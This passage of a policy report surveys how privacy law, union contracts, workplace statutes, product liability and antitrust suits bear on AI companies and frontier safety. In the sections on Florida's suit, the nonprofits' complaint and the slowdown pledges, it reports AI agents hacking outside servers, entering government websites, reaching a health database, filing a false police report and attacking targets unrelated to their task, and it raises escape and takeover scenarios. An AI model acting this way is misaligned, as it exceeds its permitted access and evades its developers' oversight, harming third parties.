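OpenAI negotiated with the Garante, Italy's data protection regulator, because it wanted to keep its Italian users and had begun to establish itself in the EU. DeepSeek's owners instead disputed the regulator's authority. They had also published the parameters of their main model, so anyone could download the model and run it without the app. The Garante could restrict a service but had no practical way to recall the model.

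### Meta's training on user posts

Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises Meta for the whole EU. In June 2024 it asked Meta to postpone a plan to train AI on public Facebook and Instagram posts by European adults. The Austrian privacy group noyb had just filed complaints about the plan in eleven countries. Meta agreed to wait, and the Irish authority asked the European Data Protection Board for a common European position.

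Meta went ahead with the training in May 2025 after making its notices clearer and its objection form easier to use. A German consumer organisation applied for an emergency injunction, but the higher regional court in Cologne refused, accepting that Meta had a legitimate interest in the training. Hamburg's data protection authority then dropped its own urgent procedure, partly because it wanted Europe's regulators to act consistently.

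The Irish authority intervened before training began, which the Garante could not do with ChatGPT. The Irish authority obtained better notices and a delay of about eleven months, but the delay applied to only one source of data. Meta released two generations of its Llama models in the meantime, and nobody asked it to test them differently.

### When a model contains personal data

The Irish request led to the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), which guides national authorities in applying the GDPR to AI models. It first addresses whether a model trained on personal data still contains any. A model that contains none is anonymous, and the GDPR does not apply to it.

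The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) concluded that AI models trained on personal data are not always anonymous. Information about people may remain "absorbed" in the parameters, even though they contain no readable record of it. A model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set or that ordinary queries would reveal such data, even by accident. The data protection authority assessing the model must consider every method that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to obtain the data. A model built to imitate a particular person's voice can never count as anonymous.

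The question of whether a model contains personal data resembles the one that divided the Munich and London courts, which disagreed over whether a model contains copies of songs or pictures. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) left authorities to decide case by case, using evidence from the developer such as steps to keep personal data out of the training set and tests of how well the model resists known attacks.

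The opinion also accepts that developers may rely on legitimate interests if they meet three requirements. The developer must have a lawful, specific and real purpose, such as building a conversational assistant. It must need the personal data for that purpose and have no less intrusive alternative. The interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh the developer's own, and weighing them includes considering whether those people could have expected this use of their data.

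If a developer trained a model unlawfully, what follows depends on where the data is now and who is using the model:

- The developer uses a model that still contains personal data. The authority decides from the facts whether the unlawful training makes the later use unlawful too.
- Another company uses such a model. The authority considers whether that company made a proper check of how the developer had obtained the data, including whether a court or regulator had already found a violation.
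- The developer makes the model anonymous before anyone uses it. The GDPR then does not cover the model's operation, so the earlier violation does not affect it. The GDPR still covers any personal data that users enter later.

Authorities can still punish developers for the original training. The GDPR also lets them order the erasure of unlawfully processed data, which could in principle mean deleting a model that contains it. No authority went that far in the cases described here. Most developers are more likely to face pressure to reduce memorisation, as with the Munich ruling.

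### Changes to EU law in 2026

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify the EU's digital laws. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) announced in June that Parliament had approved the part amending the AI Act and that the law's main provisions would remain. Member states gave final approval on June 29, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The amendments took effect in July and postponed some of the Act's deadlines.

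The data protection part is more contentious. On October 21 the member states agreed on a negotiating position that would add an article to the GDPR expressly allowing companies to use personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interests. According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), this would settle a legal dispute over a basis developers already use. The member states also decided to keep the GDPR's existing definition of personal data, White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

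The privacy group noyb called the governments' change "digital expropriation" in *AI* (2026). The European Parliament was still deeply divided in early October and did not expect to settle its own position until February 2027, according to *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026). The GDPR's rules on AI training were therefore unchanged in early December 2026.

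If the new article passes, regulators will find it harder to argue that a developer has no legal basis for training, which was the Garante's main complaint in 2023. They could still ask whether people's rights outweigh the developer's interest and enforce the duties on notices and security. The direct effect on frontier safety would be small, because the GDPR never required anyone to test a model for dangerous abilities. The larger effect could be that regulators lose leverage over developers, because it would be harder to threaten to stop training.

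### Where privacy helps safety and where it conflicts

Some GDPR duties resemble what safety advocates want for frontier models. A company must be able to show that it complies, so it has to keep records that a regulator can demand. It must carry out an impact assessment before using personal data in a way that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. If the risk remains high after precautions, it must consult the regulator before starting. Companies must also report most data breaches within 72 hours.

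However, these duties apply only when personal data is involved. If an AI agent escaped from a test and copied customer records from another company's computers, that company would probably have to report a breach. The GDPR would require no report if the agent stole only software, even though the escape would be just as alarming. Impact assessments have the same gap, because a model's ability to help design a weapon does not come from its use of personal data.

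Privacy law can also hinder safety work. The GDPR requires companies to keep personal data no longer than they need it, but investigators may need old chat logs to notice someone planning an attack over several months. The EDPB partly eases this conflict by giving better threat detection as an example of a legitimate interest, so a developer can keep logs for security if it can justify how much it keeps and for how long. A developer that deletes everything quickly to avoid having to justify keeping it would protect the privacy of all its users, including any who are planning attacks.

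Testing for bias raises a harder problem, because researchers may need to know people's ethnicity to find out whether a model treats ethnic groups differently, and the GDPR forbids the use of such sensitive data unless an exception applies. The EU's highest court has ruled that a single sensitive item can make it unlawful to use a whole data set if the item cannot be separated from the rest when the data is collected. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, made a limited exception for correcting bias in high-risk systems. The problem matters less for tests of severe harm, such as whether a model can attack a computer network, because they do not require data on ethnicity.

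### Privacy and safety techniques as a way round the law

Companies can also use privacy as an argument against oversight. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, cite Google's response to an early draft of the AI Act. Google wanted priority for techniques that protect privacy, and said these techniques would make it difficult to prove compliance with the draft's rules on data sets or to give regulators direct access to the data sets.

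Yew and Judge describe two ways such techniques can weaken the law, borrowing from the legal scholar Tim Wu's work on file-sharing networks. A company may try to move its activity outside an existing law, for example by encrypting personal data or replacing it with synthetic data. It may also try to influence future law by offering its own safety tests as a substitute for binding rules, or by arguing that the science of testing is too young to legislate on. Anthropic's Dario Amodei cited the "nascency" of that science as a reason for caution over California's SB 1047.

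The argument is hard to test because it does not depend on the techniques failing to protect anyone. Encryption that protects a user also hinders an investigator, so almost any company that adopts it will fit the theory. A useful check is whether companies in the European cases actually escaped a duty by using these techniques.

The EDPB's rule on anonymous models gives the theory some support. A developer that trained a model unlawfully can take its later use outside the GDPR by removing the personal data from it. But regulators chose that rule, and the people in the training data get some protection in return. OpenAI promoted its plans for encryption while resisting the New York Times's demand for chat logs. Those plans also fit the theory, since a company can't hand over conversations it can't read.

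The Italian fine fits less well, because OpenAI escaped it by having an Irish subsidiary and didn't need any privacy technique. Meta won approval with notices and an objection form, and the law already required some version of both.

The record on safety tests is also mixed. Companies opposed early rules by arguing that testing was immature, but the AI Act later made testing compulsory for the most powerful models, and the FRONTIER Act would require risk-management frameworks like those developers first wrote voluntarily. Legislators could draw on those practices because companies had tried them. A better test of Yew and Judge's argument would compare how companies use the same technique in countries where it does and does not reduce their legal duties.

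## Labour contracts, strikes and workplace laws

A privacy regulator can impose conditions on an AI company, but a union needs an employer to agree to its terms. Hollywood's writers and actors won their AI terms by striking in 2023, in disputes that were also about streaming pay.

### What the Hollywood unions won

The Writers Guild of America (WGA) walked out on May 2, 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release. Fortune (2023) reported that the studios thought it was too early to negotiate over AI and preferred to wait until 2026. The studios conceded in September, and WGA (2023) published the resulting AI terms as Article 72 of their agreement. The actors settled in November after 118 days on strike, and SAG-AFTRA's *TV/Theatrical Contracts 2023 Referendum Booklet* (2023) lists their terms.

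The writers' and actors' unions both agreed to new four-year contracts in 2026. WGA (2026) gives the text of the writers' contract, and the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) describes the actors'.

| | Writers, 2023 | Actors, 2023 | Main changes in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | AI is not a writer, and its text does not count as source material when the parties determine credit | No equivalent term | None |
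| Consent | Writers need the company's consent to use AI; the company can't require them to use a program that writes | Producers need signed consent to make a digital replica of an actor, and usually to use it | Actors must also consent before a producer uses a replica to dub them into another language (films and shows that start shooting from July 2027) |
| Pay | Full minimum pay, as if the AI draft did not exist | The actor's daily rate for the days the scenes would have taken in person | Minimum pay and residuals for replicas made outside the production |
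| Disclosure | The company must tell writers when it gives them AI text | 48 hours' notice before a scan; notice to the union before a producer uses a synthetic performer | Notice to either union when a studio sells a licence to train AI on its members' work |

Studios pay less for a rewrite than for an original screenplay, so a studio might have had a chatbot produce a draft and hired a writer to fix it at the lower rate. Article 72 removes this saving by requiring the studio to pay that writer at least the full minimum for a screenplay, plus the extra sum due to a writer who starts from nothing.

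Article 72 does not forbid studios from using AI or employing fewer writers. *Understanding AI* described the 2023 contracts as barring studios from replacing writers with AI, which goes further than the text.

Consent also protects actors less than it seems to, because a producer may refuse to hire someone who won't agree to a replica, as SAG-AFTRA's *FAQs on AI* acknowledges. The union responds that producers already did this, but hid the terms in the fine print or surprised actors on set. An actor now has notice and can decide whether to take the job.

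A synthetic performer is a computer-generated character that looks human but resembles no identifiable person. In 2023 producers agreed only to notify the union and bargain before using one in place of an actor. In 2026 they added that they do not intend to use one this way unless it brings "significant additional value" compared with a replica of a real actor. An arbitrator may also award the union more than the wages an actor would have earned. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections* calls the phrase "significant additional value" very subjective, so its force will depend on how arbitrators read it. Union members ratified the contract with 91.4 percent in favour, according to Screen Daily.

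### Training and testing

Neither 2023 contract stopped studios from training AI on scripts and performances they own. SAG-AFTRA told its members it could not have won a ban on training in that round, because the rules would not come from union contracts alone and the courts and the Copyright Office were still considering the question. Federal labour law would also have been an obstacle to a ban on all use of AI. Employers must bargain over wages, hours and working conditions but can decline to discuss most other subjects, and the union said it was unclear whether they must bargain over much of AI. It added that it has no control over companies it doesn't bargain with, which include most AI developers.

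In 2026 both unions won a narrow right to notice. It applies when a studio grants a paid licence to an unaffiliated company to train a commercial AI system that is open to the public. The union can then ask for a meeting about the licence, including any payment to its members, but it cannot veto the licence, and the studio can insist on confidentiality. The right does not cover free licences, tools that a studio keeps for its own use, or transfers within one corporate group. The last exclusion matters because Amazon both owns a studio and builds AI models.

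The writers have therefore taken the training dispute to other venues. WGA's *Artificial Intelligence* lists a December 2024 letter in which the guild asked the heads of seven studios and streaming companies to stop AI companies from taking writers' work. The guild has also endorsed bills that would make developers disclose the copyrighted works they train on. In October 2026 it joined the actors', directors' and musicians' unions in a brief supporting the New York Times against OpenAI.

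None of these contract terms requires anyone to test a model. The actors' regular meetings with producers may cover efforts to prevent biased results, but producers only have to attend. The 2026 contract also requires producers to limit access to performers' digital replicas and take commercially reasonable steps to prevent unauthorised copying. Safety advocates want a similar duty for the parameters of frontier models, which thieves could otherwise copy and run without safeguards.

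### Drivers in driverless trucks

The Teamsters, who represent many American truck drivers, used public safety arguments to defend jobs. In 2023 they backed AB 316, a California bill that would have required a trained human operator in self-driving vehicles weighing more than about 10,000 pounds. The legislature passed it by large margins, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. He vetoed a similar bill, AB 2286, in 2024.

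Supporters of the bills cited driverless cars that had blocked fire engines in San Francisco, and a crash in Arizona in April 2022. A truck operated by TuSimple had swerved across an interstate and hit a concrete barrier after its software followed an out-of-date command. The crash showed that the software could fail dangerously, but it is awkward evidence for the union because a safety driver was on board and did not prevent the collision.

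The industry replied that crashes involving large trucks kill nearly 6,000 people a year in America, and that a computer does not get tired, drunk or distracted. But the death toll measures the harm from existing trucks, and is little evidence of whether driverless ones would be safer.

Crash records could not have settled the argument. If human drivers cause *r* deaths per mile, an equally dangerous fleet has a probability of *e*<sup>−*rn*</sup> of driving *n* miles without a death, which falls to 5 percent when *n* is about 3/*r*. *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, applied this reasoning to the American average for all vehicles at the time, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that it was no worse than human drivers. Aurora began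 driverless freight runs in Texas in 2025 and had completed 100,000 driverless miles by that October.

Newsom justified both vetoes by saying that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles already had the power to regulate these trucks. In 2023 he also told the state's labour agency to study the effect on employment, so he treated safety and jobs as separate questions. The bill would have combined them, keeping operators in the trucks for several years while the department gathered evidence and then requiring it to report on both. Requiring evidence before a company removes a safeguard is close to what safety advocates want for frontier models. But a truck could pass every safety test and still put drivers out of work, which would have given legislators a reason to keep the operator.

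### Cranes and gates

About 45,000 dockworkers closed ports from Maine to Texas for three days in October 2024. Their union, the International Longshoremen's Association, had broken off talks that June after finding that an automated gate at a terminal in Mobile, Alabama, was admitting trucks without union labour. The dockworkers returned to work when employers offered a 62 percent pay rise over six years, but the two sides did not agree on automation until January 2025.

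Employers said modern cranes would move more containers in the same space and keep workers away from dangerous machinery. The union said the cranes would destroy jobs and that hackers could paralyse ports run by remote control. Both sides had a point. In March 2024 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, had reported that all ten of the largest American container ports already used some automation, with varied effects on safety, performance and jobs.

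The union also had an unusual ally in Donald Trump, then president-elect, who said in December 2024 that the money saved by automation was nowhere near the harm it did to workers. The final contract, which runs until 2030, keeps a ban on fully automated equipment but allows some semi-automated machines, reportedly on condition that employers add a union worker for each new semi-automated crane. The added worker protects employment in the port but does little to prevent cyberattacks. A union concerned mainly with cyberattacks would have asked for security standards and outside inspections.

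### The No Robo Bosses Act

California's unions had more success with a law about managers. In 2025, Newsom had vetoed an earlier version that covered hiring and promotion as well as discipline and dismissal. HR Dive reported that he objected to its "unfocused notification requirements" for businesses using "even the most innocuous tools".

The state's union federation then sponsored a narrower bill, SB 947, which passed by 28 votes to 10 in the Senate and 53 to 14 in the Assembly. Newsom signed it on September 30, 2026. According to the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *The California tech bills passed in session’s final hours* (2026), the bill set these rules for employers:

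- They may not fire or discipline an employee on the decision of an AI system alone.
- If an automated system was the primary evaluator, a person must review and corroborate the decision.
- Employees have a right to know that AI was used to fire or discipline them, and may ask to see the data behind the decision.

*September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Newsom vetoed several other labour-backed bills the same day, including one that would have restricted replacing mental health workers with AI. *Punching In* (Marr, 2026) reports that bills on worker surveillance and on tracking jobs lost to AI had also passed one chamber by the end of May. The unions' agenda was therefore broad, but it dealt with how employers use AI, not how developers build it.

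Human review can fail if, for example, a manager who must corroborate fifty automated warnings in a morning approves them all. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), by the legal scholar Ben Green, examines 41 such policies. Green concludes that people mostly cannot do the job these policies give them, and that the policies can make a faulty system look legitimate.

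Employers may also decide that a rule does not apply to them. Since 2023, New York City has required outside bias audits of some automated hiring tools, but only where the tool largely replaces human discretion. Researchers checked 391 employers and found that only 18 had posted an audit. Employers did not have to publish anything if they thought their managers retained enough discretion, so the researchers could not tell how many were breaking the law. SB 947 leaves room for similar arguments over whether a system was the "primary" evaluator.

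European workers have comparable rights. The GDPR restricts important decisions made by algorithms alone. The AI Act classes systems used to recruit, monitor or dismiss people as high-risk, requires employers to tell workers and their representatives before using one, and prohibits emotion recognition in the workplace. *AI regulation in the EU and the world of work* (Moore, Petrucci and Muldoon, 2025) argues that the Act still puts business interests ahead of workers' because it gives workers no way to reject AI outright. The Hollywood writers are closer to having that power, since a studio cannot make them use a chatbot to write.

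The most useful part of SB 947 for frontier safety may be the access to data. Courts and regulators will gain experience working out why an automated system reached a decision, and employers may start asking developers for record-keeping tools. But a personnel manager who reviews a dismissal does not learn whether the underlying model can attack a computer network.

There is little sign that the workplace bill displaced work on frontier safety in Sacramento. Earlier that month Newsom had signed two laws on outside scrutiny of AI, SB 813 and AB 1405. Lau and colleagues report that together they create a certification scheme for independent evaluators and a register of auditors. Legislators still passed these laws, which are much closer to safety-relevant policy than the workplace bill is.

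### Why unions divide over data centers

Unions disagree about AI partly because it takes work from some members and creates work for others. *Why Isn’t American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that US spending on data center construction reached a record $6.5 billion in July 2026 and accounted for all of that month's growth in nonresidential construction. Over two years, this spending totaled more than $133 billion. Private nonresidential construction excluding data centers was down nearly 8 percent in June from a year earlier, so many electricians, plumbers and carpenters had few other places to find work.

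In Northern Virginia, Local 26 of the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers has taken on hundreds of new apprentices because of this work. North America's Building Trades Unions, a coalition of 14 construction unions, announced a training partnership with OpenAI in March 2026. A month later, the coalition announced a labour agreement for a data center campus that Oracle and OpenAI are building in Michigan. Construction unions have also led opposition to state and national limits on data centers. A technology company that hires union labour gains an ally with influence among Democrats, who might otherwise favour a halt to construction.

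Teachers' unions have a different reason to cooperate with AI companies. Their members will have to deal with AI in classrooms whatever happens to data centers, so training is useful even to a union that distrusts the companies. The American Federation of Teachers runs an academy with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic to train teachers to use AI, and in 2025 the companies agreed to support it with $23 million. The union's president, Randi Weingarten, appeared at an event where Bernie Sanders unveiled his bill to halt data center construction, but said over the summer that her union did not support a national moratorium. The partnership may have influenced that position, though she could also have been reluctant to offend the building trades.

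The disagreement became public in August 2026, when Don Slaiman, the political coordinator of Local 26, argued in the *New York Times* that people who want to keep streaming films, banking online and talking to chatbots should support data centers. Tyler Turner, president of the Office and Professional Employees International Union, replied in the *Guardian* in September that unions should unite against building data centers because of the technology they make possible. Slaiman's members wire data centers, while Turner's work in offices, where AI is most likely to replace people.

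The main American union federation has been reluctant to take a side on AI data centers, although about seven in ten Americans oppose having one in their area. Mills Rodrigo sees this reluctance as a missed chance to lead a popular movement, but he also notes that workers' financial futures depend partly on the AI boom through the stock market. Social democrats, traditionally the unions' allies, have shown similar caution in parliament, where Chueri and Törnberg found that their speeches leaned towards investment in AI.

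AI safety groups that want union support therefore have to choose their demands carefully. A campaign to halt data center construction may win over office workers but lose electricians. Compulsory tests for frontier models would take little or no work away from electricians, unless the results led to less computing power being built. Some unions have already gone beyond workplace issues. SAG-AFTRA supported SB 1047, and several unions signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, a cross-party statement of principles. But a union loses much less by signing a statement than it would by giving up a data center contract.

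### Workers inside AI companies

The labour contracts that bear most directly on frontier safety have been those of AI developers' own staff. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed in Vox that departing OpenAI employees risked losing shares they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company. For many, those shares were their most valuable asset. OpenAI dropped the practice after the report and released former staff from the promise. Until then, an ordinary term of employment had discouraged some of the people who knew most about OpenAI's models from speaking.

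California has since given such employees some legal protection. SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, protects staff who report critical safety risks, as EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup* explains. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing these risks, so an engineer on another team who notices a problem may have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. That law mainly covers reports of illegal conduct, but a company can take serious risks with a frontier model without breaking any law.

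Managers can ignore warnings from staff even when those staff are protected from dismissal. Staff at OpenAI warned that the company was supervising its model tests poorly, but executives disregarded them to avoid delaying releases, according to a September 2026 *New York Times* report summarised by Lau and colleagues. Earlier that month Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". His post spread widely, but a researcher can resign only once and loses access to future models by leaving.

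A union at an AI developer could ask for more than SB 53 provides, such as protection for every employee who raises a concern and the right to take concerns to an outside arbitrator. An American employer would have to bargain over rules on discipline because they are working conditions, but it could probably refuse to negotiate over when to release a model. In 2025, about 300 of Google DeepMind's London staff were reportedly seeking union representation, mainly because they objected to military uses of the company's AI.

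## Consumer, product liability and antitrust suits

Anyone harmed by an AI company may be able to sue it under laws that apply to every business, whereas unions can bargain only with employers. Parents began by suing under product liability law, which makes the seller of a defective product pay for the injuries it causes. A state attorney general and several nonprofits have since asked courts to stop the development of new frontier models. Chatbot subscribers, by contrast, have sued to prevent AI companies from agreeing to slow down.

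### Chatbots as defective products

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of intimate conversations with characters on Character.AI, a companion chatbot. That October, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued its maker, Character Technologies, along with the founders and Google. The defendants argued that the chatbot's words were protected speech and that the app was a service rather than a product.

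In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. She distinguished the app's design from the ideas its characters expressed, so Garcia could sue over design choices such as the lack of an age check. Conway also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective and no appeals court reviewed her reasoning.

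The Raines made similar claims against OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT's memory and its imitation of human empathy made their son Adam dependent on it, and that OpenAI cut safety testing short to release the model ahead of a Google launch. OpenAI denies causing his death and says the chatbot urged him more than 100 times to seek help. The parents want damages and an order requiring ChatGPT to end conversations about methods of self-harm and OpenAI to undergo quarterly audits by an independent monitor. The audits would resemble safety-relevant policy in form, but the monitor would check protections for vulnerable users rather than, for example, whether a model can help make a weapon.

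OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025 and later began estimating users' ages. Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended chats that November. Besides the suits, the companies faced pressure from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law and had opened an inquiry into companion chatbots, and from parents who had testified in the Senate. Some of the changes are now compulsory in California. Lau and colleagues report that Adam's Law, signed in September 2026, requires companion chatbot operators to have crisis protocols, parental controls and outside child safety audits.

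### From one victim to a catastrophe

California's product liability law could already cover some severe harms. A design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if its risks outweigh its benefits. Both customers and bystanders can sue. If an AI agent shut down a hospital's computers and a patient died, the family would have a fairly ordinary claim, provided the court accepted that the model was a product.

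The claim would be harder to win if a criminal had used the model, because the developer would blame the criminal and the family would have to show that the company should have foreseen the crime. The doctrine would be even harder to use before anyone was injured, which is when safety rules matter most.

Liability also creates a weaker incentive to prevent very large harms, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance of causing $10 trillion in damage, and its developer is worth $1 trillion. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the developer expects to pay only $10 billion, so it has no financial reason to spend more than $10 billion on removing the danger. Insurers could narrow the gap by requiring precautions before selling coverage. But Anthropic warned investors in November 2026 that the whole insurance industry might be unable to underwrite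 a catastrophic AI incident.

### Florida's request for a halt

Florida's Republican attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI in June 2026. Tech Times' *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) describes ten consumer protection counts and an attempt to hold Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, personally liable. The state accuses the company of spurring young people to commit crimes and acts of violence. *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development* (Bonifacic, 2026) mentions an alleged connection between ChatGPT and a mass shooting.

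On September 28 Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction. Its two main parts would stop OpenAI and Altman from offering ChatGPT to minors and from developing AI models without third-party guardrails, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. Sutton (2026) reported in *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* that the state cited incidents in which OpenAI's systems had hacked outside servers and entered government websites, sometimes without the company's knowledge.

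The second part goes well beyond the original complaint. Keeping minors off ChatGPT is an obvious remedy if it harms them, but it is less clear why a consumer protection claim should let a judge control models that no consumer has used. Florida can argue that OpenAI's agents have already reached outside computers during testing, so the public is exposed before a model goes on sale. The judge would also have to justify supervising research that OpenAI does mostly in other states.

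The motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), a news article that draws on Reuters. The article also reports OpenAI's statement that it paused training its most capable models after Florida's filing and would not resume without additional safeguards. But Lau and colleagues date the pause to September 25, three days before the motion. The motion therefore can't have caused the pause, though the June suit may have added to the pressure on OpenAI. OpenAI could now argue that no order is needed, and Florida could reply that a company can end a voluntary pause whenever it likes.

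Eight more states sued OpenAI in October. That month the FTC also demanded that OpenAI and Anthropic hand over documents about safety incidents, Axios reported. Those documents could give officials a detailed record of the incidents even if Florida loses its suit.

### The nonprofits' suit

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in a state court in San Francisco. The plaintiffs were Public Citizen, a consumer group; Heat Initiative, which campaigns for children's safety online; the Alliance for Secure AI; and the Irreplaceable Education Fund. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026).

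Their borrowed legal frame is California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids "any unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business act or practice". The word "unlawful" lets a plaintiff take a violation of almost any other law and sue over it as unfair competition. The nonprofits' argument runs as follows:

1. California law treats as a public nuisance anything that injures health or obstructs the free use of property, if it affects a considerable number of people.
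2. Frontier developers endanger public health and interfere with property such as computer systems.
3. Their work is therefore an unlawful business practice.
4. A court can forbid such a practice even if a company only "proposes to engage" in it, so nobody has to wait for a catastrophe.

Bot Mutiny lists the five practices that the nonprofits call unlawful. Two involve research toward AI that improves itself and toward artificial general intelligence or superintelligence. The other three involve deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, that hack other people's computers, or that can escape their developers' control.

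Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins with the Hugging Face incident of July, which involved hundreds of OpenAI's agents. It then cites later episodes, including access to an Australian government health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. Companies have disclosed some of these intrusions, so the defendants will find it hard to deny them. The parties will dispute how much a few intrusions, most of which did little damage, prove about future ones.

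### Executives' warnings as evidence

The nonprofits quote the companies' leaders to connect small incidents to a catastrophe. Altman said in 2015 that "AI will probably most likely lead to the end of the world". Amodei put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at about 25 percent. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, has spoken of "civilization destruction".

A plaintiff can usually use a defendant's own statements against it, even when hearsay rules would exclude the same words from somebody else. The statements may also help prove what the defendant knew. In 2017, a California appeals court held paint manufacturers liable for a public nuisance for promoting lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous.

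Some of the quotations are weak evidence. Altman made his remark before any of the products at issue existed, and Amodei's 25 percent is a personal estimate in which he does not identify which company would cause the harm. Anthropic's warning about insurance is stronger evidence because it comes from a November 2026 filing for the company's stock market listing, and companies face liability if they mislead investors in such filings.

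Executives may now be less frank, as may engineers, whose memos can become evidence. Legislators would then hear less from people who know the technology well. Securities law limits such silence, but only for companies that sell shares to the public.

### Standing, proof, remedy and preemption

The nonprofits must first show that they have standing to sue. Since 2004, private plaintiffs under the Unfair Competition Law have had to show that they lost money or property. The four groups claim to have diverted resources from other work to address the dangers of AI. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state's highest court accepted this kind of loss if an organisation diverts resources to protect an existing mission and not to prepare a lawsuit. A year later, the US Supreme Court took a much stricter view of diverted resources, so choosing a state court was sensible venue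 shopping. Florida does not have this problem, because a state attorney general can generally enforce consumer protection law without showing a loss to the state.

Proving harm may be the largest obstacle. The groups need to persuade a judge that developing the next model is itself a nuisance, before anyone knows what it will be able to do. The defendants can point to AI's benefits, which a court would weigh, and argue that better containment of agents would deal with the known incidents at far lower cost than a halt.

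The defendants can also argue that California's legislature chose to allow their work when it passed SB 53, which regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk without banning development. Courts may not use the Unfair Competition Law to forbid what another statute clearly permits. The nonprofits could reply that requiring a company to publish a safety plan does not permit it to create a nuisance.

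A broad order would be difficult to write. A company must be able to tell from an injunction what it may not do, but researchers disagree about what counts as artificial general intelligence. It might be unclear whether an update that fixes a security flaw in Claude is a new model. The order would also leave foreign developers and American companies outside the suit free to continue. California judges can decline to hear a case if the remedy would require them to do an administrative agency's work.

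Preemption is a smaller obstacle for now. Congress has not passed a law overriding state rules on frontier models, and most proposals to do so exempt laws that apply to all businesses. But a judgment that stopped training would look much like state regulation of AI development, and Congress could write a clause to override it.

### The September slowdown pledges

Two months before the nonprofits sued to stop frontier development, the companies' leaders called for slowing it. On September 12, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and in the July incident a swarm of agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

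He proposed three steps, which did not have to happen strictly in order:

- Frontier companies give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, so that they can check safety work and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this step immediately.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

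Amodei acknowledged that parts of the second step were "legally challenging" and asked the government to mediate or "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman agreed the same day and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. He added, "we do not believe we need to wait for an anti-trust exemption". Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay without making similar commitments, according to Lau and colleagues.

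Later that month, after its pause in training, OpenAI announced that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns. On September 29 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceX's AI division and the chipmaker Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump that provides for internal controls and independent auditors. These measures were voluntary, and no ruling in any of the suits had required them.

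### The subscribers' antitrust suit

Six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division in federal court in California. They hope to represent paying subscribers nationwide. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down and that slower progress makes a subscription less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

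The plaintiffs share some of the fears behind the slowdown. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between powerful companies controlled its safety. The plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Antitrust law generally protects such requests, so the suit depends on showing that the companies made a private agreement.

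Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements "in restraint of trade", so a court first asks whether there was an agreement. Competitors may act alike at the same time without breaking the law if each decides alone. The subscribers rely on the public endorsements of September 12. They also cite a July statement in which senior staff at several labs acknowledged strong competitive pressure not to slow down alone, according to the commentator Vanderpool.

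A company can publicly praise a proposal without promising to carry it out. Two of the four companies announced no commitment, and OpenAI had its own reason to pause after its agents entered government websites. The case would be much stronger if discovery produced a message from one company offering to delay a model provided that another did too. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, described voluntary actions that Anthropic had taken towards his proposed principles for AI legislation. If Anthropic decided on its own to take those actions, they involved no agreement.

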